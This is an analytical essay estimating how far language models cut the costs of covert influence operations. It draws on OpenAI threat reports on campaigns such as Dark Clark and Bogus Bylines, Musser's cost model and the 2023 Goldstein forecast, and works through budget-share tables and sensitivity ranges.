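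This comes close to the test for a binding constraint, because the content stayed much the same while the distribution varied. Total views differed about 2,600-fold, but views per follower differed less than fourfold. The tweets weren't identical, and six is a small sample, but better writing could hardly have closed a 2,600-fold gap.

OpenAI rates each operation on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised before he joined the company as an investigator.

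| Level | How far the operation spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, with no breakout |
| 2 | Several platforms, with no evidence that real people picked it up |
| 3 | Several platforms, with some spread to real communities |
| 4 | Mainstream news media |
| 5 | Prominent people, such as politicians or celebrities, amplify it |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence |

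The scale records the furthest point a message reached, and is a poor measure of how many people saw it. Rybar's operation rated a 3, although many of the accounts that posted its material had tens of thousands of followers. A campaign defending Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina, rated at the low end of 4 because regional news sites published some of its articles. Its typical Facebook post got fewer than ten reactions. A higher rating therefore doesn't mean more exposures or a lower cost per exposure.

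### The record since 2024

The first report, OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, came out in May 2024. None of the five operations it described rated above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*, and none relied on AI text alone. According to Michigan Public (2024), Nimmo said at the time that AI helped operators produce more and translate better but didn't solve their main problem, distribution.

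The table lists those five together with later operations that OpenAI rated.

| Operation | Reported | Main uses of OpenAI's models | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| First five operations | May 2024 | Comments, articles, account biographies, research, code, translation | 2 at most |
| Iranian fake news sites | August 2024 | Articles for five websites, comments | Low 2 |
| Rudnev campaign, Argentina | February 2026 | News stories, comments, translation | Low 4 |
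| Russian campaign in Africa | February 2026 | Articles, social media posts | Low 4 |
| Rybar | February 2026 | Posts, comments, translation | High 3 |
| Chinese campaign on US tariffs | June 2026 | Comments, cartoons, work reports | 1 |
| False think tank | August 2026 | Promotional posts | Low 3 |
| "Dark Clark", Russia | October 2026 | Internal reports | 5 |
| "Bogus Bylines", Iran | October 2026 | Editing and pitching articles, comments | 4 for articles, 2 for comments |

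Johnson notes in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) that few of OpenAI's cases have risen above level 1 or 2. But six of the seven 2026 cases in the table reached at least level 3. OpenAI may have become more selective about which cases it writes up. Operators may also be changing their methods, since all four operations at level 4 or 5 got stories into news outlets. The Russian campaign in Africa used an invented academic, "Dr Manuel Godsin", whose byline appeared on 53 articles. The largest of the campaign's Facebook pages that OpenAI describes had about 3,000 followers.

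OpenAI concluded that campaigns placing stories in established media seem to reach a wider audience than those using fake accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The ratings alone can't support this, because any operation that gets into mainstream media scores at least a 4 by definition. Nobody has published readership figures for the planted articles that would show whether it is true.

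Bans often fail to end an operation. OpenAI's *Iranian influence nexus* (2025) describes five accounts working for two Iranian operations that the company had disrupted the year before. One of them, known as Storm-2035, appeared again in the June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). That October, OpenAI (2025) reported that a Russian operation had returned after a ban, using tools from several AI companies and making more short videos, but still drew few views. The operation also made adverts for what looked like ordinary Russian businesses, so its operators were probably a commercial firm that did other work besides propaganda.

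### Dark Clark

In the October 2026 operation that OpenAI calls Dark Clark, Russian operators ran the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on India's relations with Latin America. The operation is named after the centre's invented head, "Mia Clark". The operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, but they also tried to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia.

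According to Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, the operators used Clark's name to hire researchers in Latin America, pay their salaries and direct their work. The researchers apparently did not know who employed them. The centre published more than 60 articles, and its staff seem to have produced most of the original material themselves.

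The operators paid people to write 60 articles, although they had access to ChatGPT, which could have written them for a few dollars. They were presumably paying for an organisation that would seem legitimate to anyone who phoned it or looked it up online, with real employees who believed in their work. This suggests that credibility was harder for them to get than text.

The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write internal reports to an unknown superior. The reports discussed wage scales and whom to hire or fire, so OpenAI concluded that the operators probably ran the centre and weren't just watching it. In most of the incidents, OpenAI didn't see them use its models to create campaign material. The exceptions included fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

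Some of the fakes had visible effects. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, the group released a fake recording of a state water company employee saying that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied it. In Peru, the operators claimed to have sent schools an email that appeared to come from Lima's education authority. It told them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. The operators reported that some schools did so and sent back photographs. OpenAI confirmed that matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

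An email like that takes a few minutes to write by hand, so a model could save almost no time. It worked because of the false identity, and newspapers then gave it an audience. The recording is better evidence that content matters, because the deception depended entirely on a convincing voice.

It is unclear how much the research centre contributed to the rating of 5. The incidents that drew official responses came from forged messages and recordings, and the centre may still have been building a reputation for later use. The operators' own account is not reliable evidence, because OpenAI found they also took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

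### Bogus Bylines

The Iranian operators posed as seven invented journalists to offer small and medium-sized outlets articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. Between July 2025 and October 2026, about a dozen outlets published or republished almost 100 of these articles. The operators used ChatGPT to improve the English of the long articles and draft the emails to editors. They also used it to write batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which got few likes, views or replies.

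The same people used the same model for both the articles, which rated a 4, and the comments, which rated a 2. The articles rated higher because editors could offer them readers, while the accounts posting the comments had few or none. The comparison is imperfect because a long article also takes more effort and gives an author more room to make a case.

Good English may well have been a constraint earlier, when outlets decided whether to accept an article. Darren Linvill, whose work on fake accounts on X was described above, told NPR that AI helped the operators write text that felt authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. They could have paid a professional editor for the same help. If the editor charged $100 an article, 100 articles would cost $10,000 over 15 months, which a government could easily afford. The model's main advantage here was probably that the operators didn't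 have to find an editor who was willing to do the work and could keep quiet about it.

Some of the placements were less impressive than the number suggests, and after getting published, the operators still had to get people to read and care. One persona posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, where staff don't review posts before they appear. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but a follower count doesn't measure readership, and Johnson reports that the articles often drew few comments or reactions.

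### Borrowed research and hired commenters

The International Burke Institute, a fake think tank that OpenAI exposed in August 2026, had little need for AI-written articles. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the institute's listed experts and found that 34 had been copied from other publications, some under the wrong author's name. Operators in Russia used ChatGPT mainly to write posts promoting the site. They also repeatedly asked it for Russian summaries of recent posts from a dozen Telegram channels in other languages, monitoring that an analyst would otherwise do.

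The copied work drew credibility from the reputations of the people who wrote it. One listed expert, Susan Ariel Aaronson of George Washington University, said she had no connection with the institute (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, 2026). The institute maintains that it is a legitimate think tank. Typical posts got few views, though some of the Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers. In *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Jessica Brandt, a former US official who worked on foreign influence, argues that AI is speeding up such operations but not wholly transforming them.

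The Chinese campaign against American data centres also lacked an audience. Its operators probably worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients, according to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). They used ChatGPT to turn a regional newspaper's story about electricity prices into comic strips and to write code to manage accounts on several platforms. In a work report, they proposed combining unpaid Facebook posts with adverts, so they evidently knew that good comic strips would not attract readers on their own. A second Chinese campaign, on tariffs, got a rating of 1, and most of its posts drew little or no reaction.

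OpenAI's February report gives the best recent evidence on staffing. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement used ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations" against dissidents and foreign politicians. According to one status report, 300 people worked on this in a single province, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. The teams ran thousands of accounts and used models for monitoring, profiling people, translating, writing and preparing internal documents.

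According to one update, the user's unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of them (less than 0.3%) got more than 300 shares or comments. At 15 posts an hour, writing 50,000 by hand would take about 3,300 hours, or 11 hours for each of 300 people. The user didn't say whether the same 300 people wrote them or how long it took, and the teams posted far more on Chinese networks. Even so, writing for foreigners could have taken up only a small part of the working year.

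The rest of the work included filing false complaints to get dissidents' accounts removed, forging documents, and harassing people in person. A model can help with the paperwork for much of this, but people have to do the in-person harassment. In one incident the user described, plain-clothes officers put up a hostile poster outside a critic's family home.

### Savings on management, translation and reporting

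Musser's cost model ends when someone approves a post. The threat reports describe a good deal of salaried work that happens before or after that point.

Some operators use AI to translate between their own staff. The Rudnev campaign had Russian-speaking users, a contractor in Pakistan who wrote prompts in English, and an audience in Argentina. One of the Russian speakers had ChatGPT translate instructions into English, apparently for a colleague of the contractor. In the African campaign, a user who mostly wrote in English pasted in a manager's Russian comments on drafts. Such an operation would otherwise need bilingual managers or staff who share a language. A model lets it hire wherever labour is cheapest, which could be worth more than the hours saved on translating.

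Operators also use AI for reporting. The Pakistani contractor's instructions set a quota of 20 posts a day for each account and demanded a daily update. A Chinese operation that OpenAI called Sneer Review used ChatGPT to write an internal performance review, as well as comments in English, Chinese and Urdu, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025). The operators also generated critical comments about a Taiwanese video game, then an article claiming that the game had met with widespread backlash.

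None of the reports gives a cost for this work, so any estimate has to rest on assumptions. Suppose ten employees each earn $1,000 a month and spend half an hour of an eight-hour day on daily reports, and a part-time translator costs another $500 a month. If a model cuts that half hour to five minutes, it saves 5.2% of the employees' time, worth $520 a month. Replacing the translator saves another $500. Ten subscriptions at $20 a month cost $200, so the net saving is $820 a month, or about 8% of the $10,500 staff bill.

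Real operations pay for such subscriptions. Lautman describes invoices for ChatGPT and Claude that investigators traced to Politology, a Russian network with roots in Prigozhin's operations. (Dark Clark's operators repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology, but OpenAI couldn't establish that they belonged to it.) At $20 a month, a subscription costs $240 a year, about a quarter of what a writer on the Internet Research Agency's American desk earned in a month.

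The operation saves the $820 only if it employs fewer people or gives its staff more useful work. They may write longer reports instead. A funder could be worse off, because a model makes it easy to produce a polished account of a campaign that nobody noticed, and Dark Clark's reports were already exaggerated.

### What an AI company can't see

OpenAI can see only how people use its own models. It found that Dark Clark's operators used ChatGPT mainly for reports, but they may have written their propaganda with something else. The Chinese law enforcement user's reports mentioned experiments with two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, and the content that OpenAI traced to those teams didn't appear to come from OpenAI's models. A study of ChatGPT accounts alone could therefore find an operation's internal reports and miss its propaganda.

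Operators also move between companies' models. The October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) linked an operation that Anthropic had exposed that year to an actor OpenAI had banned the year before. Anthropic's cases involve deeper automation than most of OpenAI's. In Anthropic's for-hire case, the operator used the model to decide when each of 100 personas should comment, like or share. Microsoft counted CopyCop's AI videos by following the campaign across the internet, so its count can include output from any company's model. The companies' disclosures are hard to add together because they count different things and may cover the same operators twice.

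A company may also not see what an operator does after a model refuses a request. In mid-October 2025, the Chinese user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister, and the model refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on a campaign with much the same plan, so the refusal seems to have hindered the operation very little.

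OpenAI chooses which cases to publish and rates them on a scale that one of its investigators designed. It has a reason to find that its product did little harm, and it announced its first report with the line "no significant audience increase due to our services". It also has reasons to emphasise threats, especially in the June report, whose subject was foreign criticism of data centres and of OpenAI itself. Outsiders can look up the public posts and news stories to judge their reach, but they can't read the prompts, so they have to trust the company about what the model did.

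Even a fair rating measures the whole operation, not the model's contribution. Dark Clark might have reached level 5 without ChatGPT. Antoniuk quotes OpenAI as saying that the two October operations resembled complex ones from before AI but "used AI to make some of the workflows easier".

The reports are useful despite these limits. Brandt wants AI companies to publish them as routinely as social media companies do, because AI companies see activity that platforms and governments may miss. After OpenAI shared what it knew about the Burke Institute, for example, Meta disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram.

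### Weak operations or early detection

Low ratings could mean that the operations were ineffective, or that somebody stopped them before they could grow. An AI company's ban stops an operation from generating new text with the company's models but doesn't remove existing posts, so it doesn't explain why those posts had so few views. The ban could still have prevented the operation from building an audience over the following year.

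In the cases with known dates, operations that ran longer did not spread further, which suggests that early bans are not the main explanation. The Rudnev campaign's fake news pages dated from mid-October 2025, and it had reached a low 4 by the February report. The Burke Institute's website had been publishing since about October 2025 but was at a low 3 the following August. Bogus Bylines had been placing articles for over a year when OpenAI exposed it, and its comments still drew almost no response. The choice of route seems to have mattered more than time, though only a few cases have known dates.

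Social media platforms catch some operations early. By the Chinese user's count, platforms removed almost 200 of the accounts used against Takaichi in the first few days. But the accounts that OpenAI could still find had also done badly. Their YouTube videos had at most four views each, and their most popular image on the art site Pixiv had 108. Removals may have eliminated the more successful accounts, but the remaining ones seem to be the work of people who had no way to reach Japanese voters.

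Weak distribution is therefore the likelier explanation for most of the operations that AI companies have caught. The ones they haven't caught may be better. Some of CopyCop's fabricated stories spread widely, for example, and it probably runs its models on its own servers, where AI companies can't monitor their use.

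## How much the whole bill falls

An operation's total cost falls by content's share of that cost times the saving on content (s × r). The Internet Research Agency's 2014 budget gives a rough upper limit. According to leaked papers that BuzzFeed described, the Agency was on course to spend over $10 million that year, half of it in cash. If all the cash went on wages and everyone on the payroll did nothing but write, writing made up half the budget. A language model that cut the cost of writing by 70%, about the most that Musser expects, would then have saved the Agency $3.5 million of its $10 million, or 35%.

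The real saving would have been smaller, since the payroll also covered accountants and technicians. If people who didn't write earned a third of the wages, the bill would fall by 23%. The 80% saving that Musser's formula gives for late-2026 models would raise the maximum fall slightly, to 40%, and the maximum can't pass 50% even if writing is free.

This ceiling applies to the Agency as a whole. Content may have made up as much as 60% of its American desk's spending, so a 70% saving on content could have cut that desk's costs by up to 42%.

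### Counting only the writing

The estimates below cover three kinds of operation: a comment farm, which pays people to post short messages from fake accounts; a network of false news sites; and a front organisation with recruited staff. The comment farm's content share comes from the budget of the Agency's American desk and depends on a guess about how the desk's staff spent their time. No comparable budget has come to light for the other two, so their content shares are assumptions.

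| Operation | Content share (assumed) | Saving on content (assumed) | Fall in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment farm | 20–60% | 80% | 16–48% |
| False news sites | 5–40% | 90% | 4.5–36% |
| Front organisation | 10–30% | 30% | 3–9% |

The 80% saving for the comment farm assumes that someone still checks every post. An operator who had been buying ready-made comments at 5 euro cents each would save much less.

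For the news sites, the low share describes a network that copies nearly all its articles, and the high share describes one that pays people to rewrite them. Paying people to rewrite 94 articles a day, DC Weekly's average output, would cost about $7,700 a month. That would be 40% of the budget only if the network's other expenses were about $11,500 a month. A network that runs hundreds of sites and makes its own videos probably spends more than that on other things, so the share for rewriting would be well below 40%. The 90% saving assumes that the operators publish most articles with little or no checking, as DC Weekly's evidently did. That saving is probably too high for a network that copies nearly all its articles, because most of its remaining writing is invented stories that people craft by hand.

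A front organisation could in principle replace all its writers with a language model, but its employees also make it look genuine. The 30% figure is based on the assumption that they keep their jobs and use a model to edit, translate and draft. A front that copies its articles from elsewhere, as the International Burke Institute did, can save even less.

### Adding accounts and staff work

Models can also run personas and do office work. Multiplying each budget line by the fraction saved on it and adding the results gives a total saving that includes these tasks. All the numbers in the next table are assumptions except those in the last two rows, which are calculated from the others.

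| | Comment farm | False news sites | Front organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content share | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Account upkeep share | 25% | 15% | 5% |
| Staff work share | 20% | 30% | 45% |
| Distribution and other costs | 15% | 35% | 30% |
| Saving on content | 80% | 90% | 30% |
| Saving on account upkeep | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Saving on staff work | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| **Fall from content alone** | 32% | 18% | 6% |
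| **Fall from all three** | 48.5% | 31.5% | 17.5% |

For the comment farm, the sum is 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.485.

The saving on accounts is 50% because a model can do most of the work of building and running a persona but can't supply phone numbers or stop a platform from removing it. The saving on staff work is 20%, more than twice the 8% a small team would save from reports and translation alone, to allow for further savings on research, monitoring and programming. There is no saving on distribution in this scenario.

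The front organisation's saving nearly triples because management and reporting make up so much of its budget. Dark Clark's operators used ChatGPT mostly for this kind of reporting, though nobody outside the operation knows whether they employed fewer people as a result.

These totals are only as good as the assumptions, so it is worth changing them one at a time. In the next table, the content share varies over the range used for writing alone, while the other lines shrink or grow in proportion. The saving on content runs from 50% to 98% for the comment farm and the news sites, and from 10% to 80% for the front organisation. The saving on accounts runs from 10% to 90%, and on staff work from 5% to 50%. (All these ranges are assumptions too.)

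| What changes | Comment farm | False news sites | Front organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content share | 38–59% | 21–46% | 16–19% |
| Saving on content | 37–56% | 24–33% | 14–28% |
| Saving on account upkeep | 39–59% | 26–38% | 16–20% |
| Saving on staff work | 46–55% | 27–41% | 11–31% |

For the news sites, the content share matters most. It moves the estimate by about 26 percentage points, so a leaked budget would narrow the estimate more than another test of how well models write. For the front organisation, the saving on staff work matters most, at about 20 points, followed by the saving on content, at about 14. For the comment farm, the content share and the saving on accounts matter about equally, but the saving on accounts is harder to estimate because it depends on what platforms do next.

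The comment farm's total cost falls by 15% if every assumption is at its least favourable, and by 80% if every one is at its most favourable. Even in the most favourable case, the operation costs a fifth of what it did before, while the price of text falls to a hundredth.

### What a saving buys

An operator who keeps the same budget can use the saving to do more. If the total cost of a given amount of activity falls by a fraction F, the same money buys

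1 / (1 − F)

times as much. A 35% saving buys 1 / 0.65, or about 1.5 times as much. The 48.5% for the comment farm buys 1.9 times as much, and the front organisation's 17.5% buys 1.2 times as much.

This holds only if the operator can increase every item in the budget together, with 50% more accounts, staff and reach. The operator is most likely to run short of accounts. Musser doubts that operators could expand without limit even if text were free, because platforms would detect many of their accounts.

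If the Agency could not have kept more accounts running in 2014 and had put the whole $3.5 million saving back into writing, its $5 million writing budget would have bought 3.3 times as many posts, all from the same accounts. We assume that each doubling of posts from the same accounts raises exposures by 20%, since most of the extra posts reach people who already follow them. Exposures would have risen by 37%, compared with 54% if every budget line could grow. If followers tired of the extra posts and left, exposures might not have risen at all.

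### More posts for the same money

Budgets may not shrink when content gets cheaper. If a post costs 80% less and the operator orders five times as many, spending on posts stays the same. Operators have a reason to order more, because their managers can count posts but not changed minds. The Rudnev campaign, for example, had a quota of 20 posts a day for each account, and such a quota is much easier to raise once a model does the writing.

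Musser suggests that operators also face less pressure to save money because their results are hard to measure. A ministry that can't tell whether a campaign worked has no obvious point at which to stop spending, and its in-house writers face less pressure to cut costs than a specialised firm does. DC Weekly and Operation Overload both increased their output, but nobody outside them knows whether they also spent more.

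Spending could even go up. An operator who had nothing worth promoting may buy adverts once a model supplies decent videos, so content would cost less but distribution would cost more.

### Who gains most

A state agency with a full staff may save the least money. If it keeps all its writers, its wage bill doesn't change, and it gets the 35% only as extra output. The agency can move people to other work, such as finding sympathetic journalists, but a good comment writer may be bad at that.

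A for-hire firm keeps whatever it saves until its clients or competitors notice. If a firm charges $1 million for a campaign that costs it $800,000 to run, a 35% fall in its costs, to $520,000, raises its profit from $200,000 to $480,000. It can also use the same software for several clients. Musser expects such firms to adopt language models sooner than scattered government offices, partly because a central management can decide to switch. Clients' costs don't fall at first, but over time competition should lead firms to pass on some of the saving.

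For a state whose staff write the target language badly, better text matters more than the saving. Musser notes that operators who make frequent language mistakes may have to rely on volume, because carefully built personas would be exposed in conversation. A model lets them try such personas. If better text makes a campaign 54% more persuasive per exposure, each changed mind costs 35% less, which matches the Agency's ceiling without any saving on wages. The 54% is only for comparison, because nobody has measured how much a model improves on poor text. Models may still get local habits of speech wrong.

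Musser's cost model doesn't cover newcomers, because it assumes a propaganda outlet that has already paid to recruit people and set up accounts. By the Agency's 2014 quota, 100 personas need about six employees, who would cost $36,000 over six months at $1,000 a month each. If one employee with a $20-a-month subscription can now do the same work, the bill falls to about $6,100, which a local party or a rich individual could easily afford. A language model would then make a campaign possible for someone who could raise $6,100 but not $36,000.

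A language model doesn't give newcomers an audience, and they start with no followers or friendly news outlets. They gain most where somebody is obliged to read what they send. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry et al., 2023) gives two examples that predate ChatGPT. In 2019 a Harvard medical student submitted comments written by GPT-2 to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme as though they came from ordinary citizens, and volunteers could not tell them from human-written ones. In a later experiment, researchers sent over 30,000 emails to 7,132 American state legislators, half of them written by GPT-3 and half by students. The legislators answered the GPT-3 emails slightly less often on some topics, and there was no detectable difference on others. Sending an email or a consultation response costs almost nothing, so writing it accounts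 for nearly all of the total cost, and cheaper writing lowers that total almost in proportion.

Of the four, the state that writes the target language badly probably gains the most. It can already afford accounts, adverts and staff, and the model supplies fluent writing, the one thing it had trouble buying. A newcomer saves a larger percentage but is likely to have too few readers.

### The 2023 forecast

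Goldstein, Musser, DiResta and colleagues based their report partly on a workshop with 30 experts in October 2021. They sorted the likely effects of language models into changes in actors, behaviour and content. The table compares their seven predictions with what researchers and AI companies had documented by late 2026.

| Prediction | Record |
|---|---|
| **Actors:** more propagandists, of more kinds | Unproven, since most known operators are still governments or people working for them |
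| **Actors:** for-hire firms matter more | Plausible, with several recent cases |
| **Behaviour:** larger campaigns | Right about output, much less so about audiences |
| **Behaviour:** existing methods become cheaper | Right, particularly for translation and internal reports |
| **Behaviour:** new tactics, such as one-on-one chatbots | Effective in experiments, rare in known operations |
| **Content:** more credible and persuasive messages | Right for operators who wrote badly before |
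| **Content:** propaganda is harder to discover | Mixed |

The evidence for or against the arrival of new actors is weak. AI companies see only the people who use their models, so a small group running an open-weight model on its own computer might never be counted. A rise in the number of exposed operations could mean that more people are looking for them.

For-hire firms appear often. An Istanbul company built the platform aimed at Malaysia, and a commercial operator ran the 100 personas that Anthropic found. OpenAI thought the Iranian campaign with the invented journalists also resembled a for-hire business (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*). But governments were already turning to such firms before language models were good, so AI may have strengthened the trend without causing it.

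Goldstein and colleagues predicted that language models would make influence operations harder to discover, because investigators often catch campaigns by finding the same text in many places, and a model would write something different each time. They were right about the text, but they gave less weight to the new evidence that models would create. Operators left prompts and refusal messages in their articles, and those who used a company's chatbot gave its investigators a record of their requests. An operator who runs an open-weight model carefully leaves neither, so the prediction may still come true, or may already have come true in cases nobody has found.

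The forecast seems to have been most wrong about the need to hire people. Goldstein and colleagues describe a Russian front outlet that was exposed when an editor noticed that its invented journalists had plagiarised one another. Other Russian operators then hired real freelancers who didn't know whom they were working for, and some began to look into their employer. Goldstein and colleagues argued that a language model would make both risks unnecessary. Yet the people behind Dark Clark had ChatGPT and still hired unwitting researchers, in what OpenAI called "the most complex attempt to run a front identity" it had disrupted. One operation doesn't refute the argument, but these operators evidently still had reasons to hire people even with a supply of good text.

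It would be unfair to judge the report too strictly, because it gives no dates or probabilities, and its section on technical progress says its projections are "not intended as explicit forecasts". The one judgement it makes with high confidence, that language models would be useful for influence operations, was right. It also identified free, easy-to-use writing tools as something that could speed up adoption, and ChatGPT had come out about two months before the report was published.

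Musser's cost model, published the same year, is the closest numerical counterpart. It predicts a saving of up to 70% on a short post, which still looks reasonable for an operation that keeps its reviewers. If content is less than half the budget, that figure overstates the saving on the whole operation by a factor of at least two.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, broadly fits these estimates. It finds that people have used AI for manipulation in the real world, but not yet widely, and that there is little systematic evidence that AI-generated content works better than human-made content. It also notes that getting content in front of people often costs more than generating it.

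It reports that only around 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated. This probably underestimates AI's share, because short AI-written posts are very hard to recognise, and much of what influence operations publish is slanted but not false, so nobody flags it. Even if the true share were ten times higher, people would still be producing nine-tenths of the flagged material without AI, as one would expect if most misleading content comes from ordinary users and domestic politicians, who never had to spend much to write a post.

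The report leaves open whether the risk will rise sharply or level off. It could rise, for example, because people increasingly depend on AI systems for advice and company. An operator who could influence what those systems tell their users would save on distribution, the one budget item where the three operations above save nothing. If a network of false news sites could halve its distribution and other costs (again an assumption), its total bill would fall by 49% instead of 31.5%. So far, attempts to persuade people through an assistant they already use have had small effects, even when the researchers controlled the assistant.
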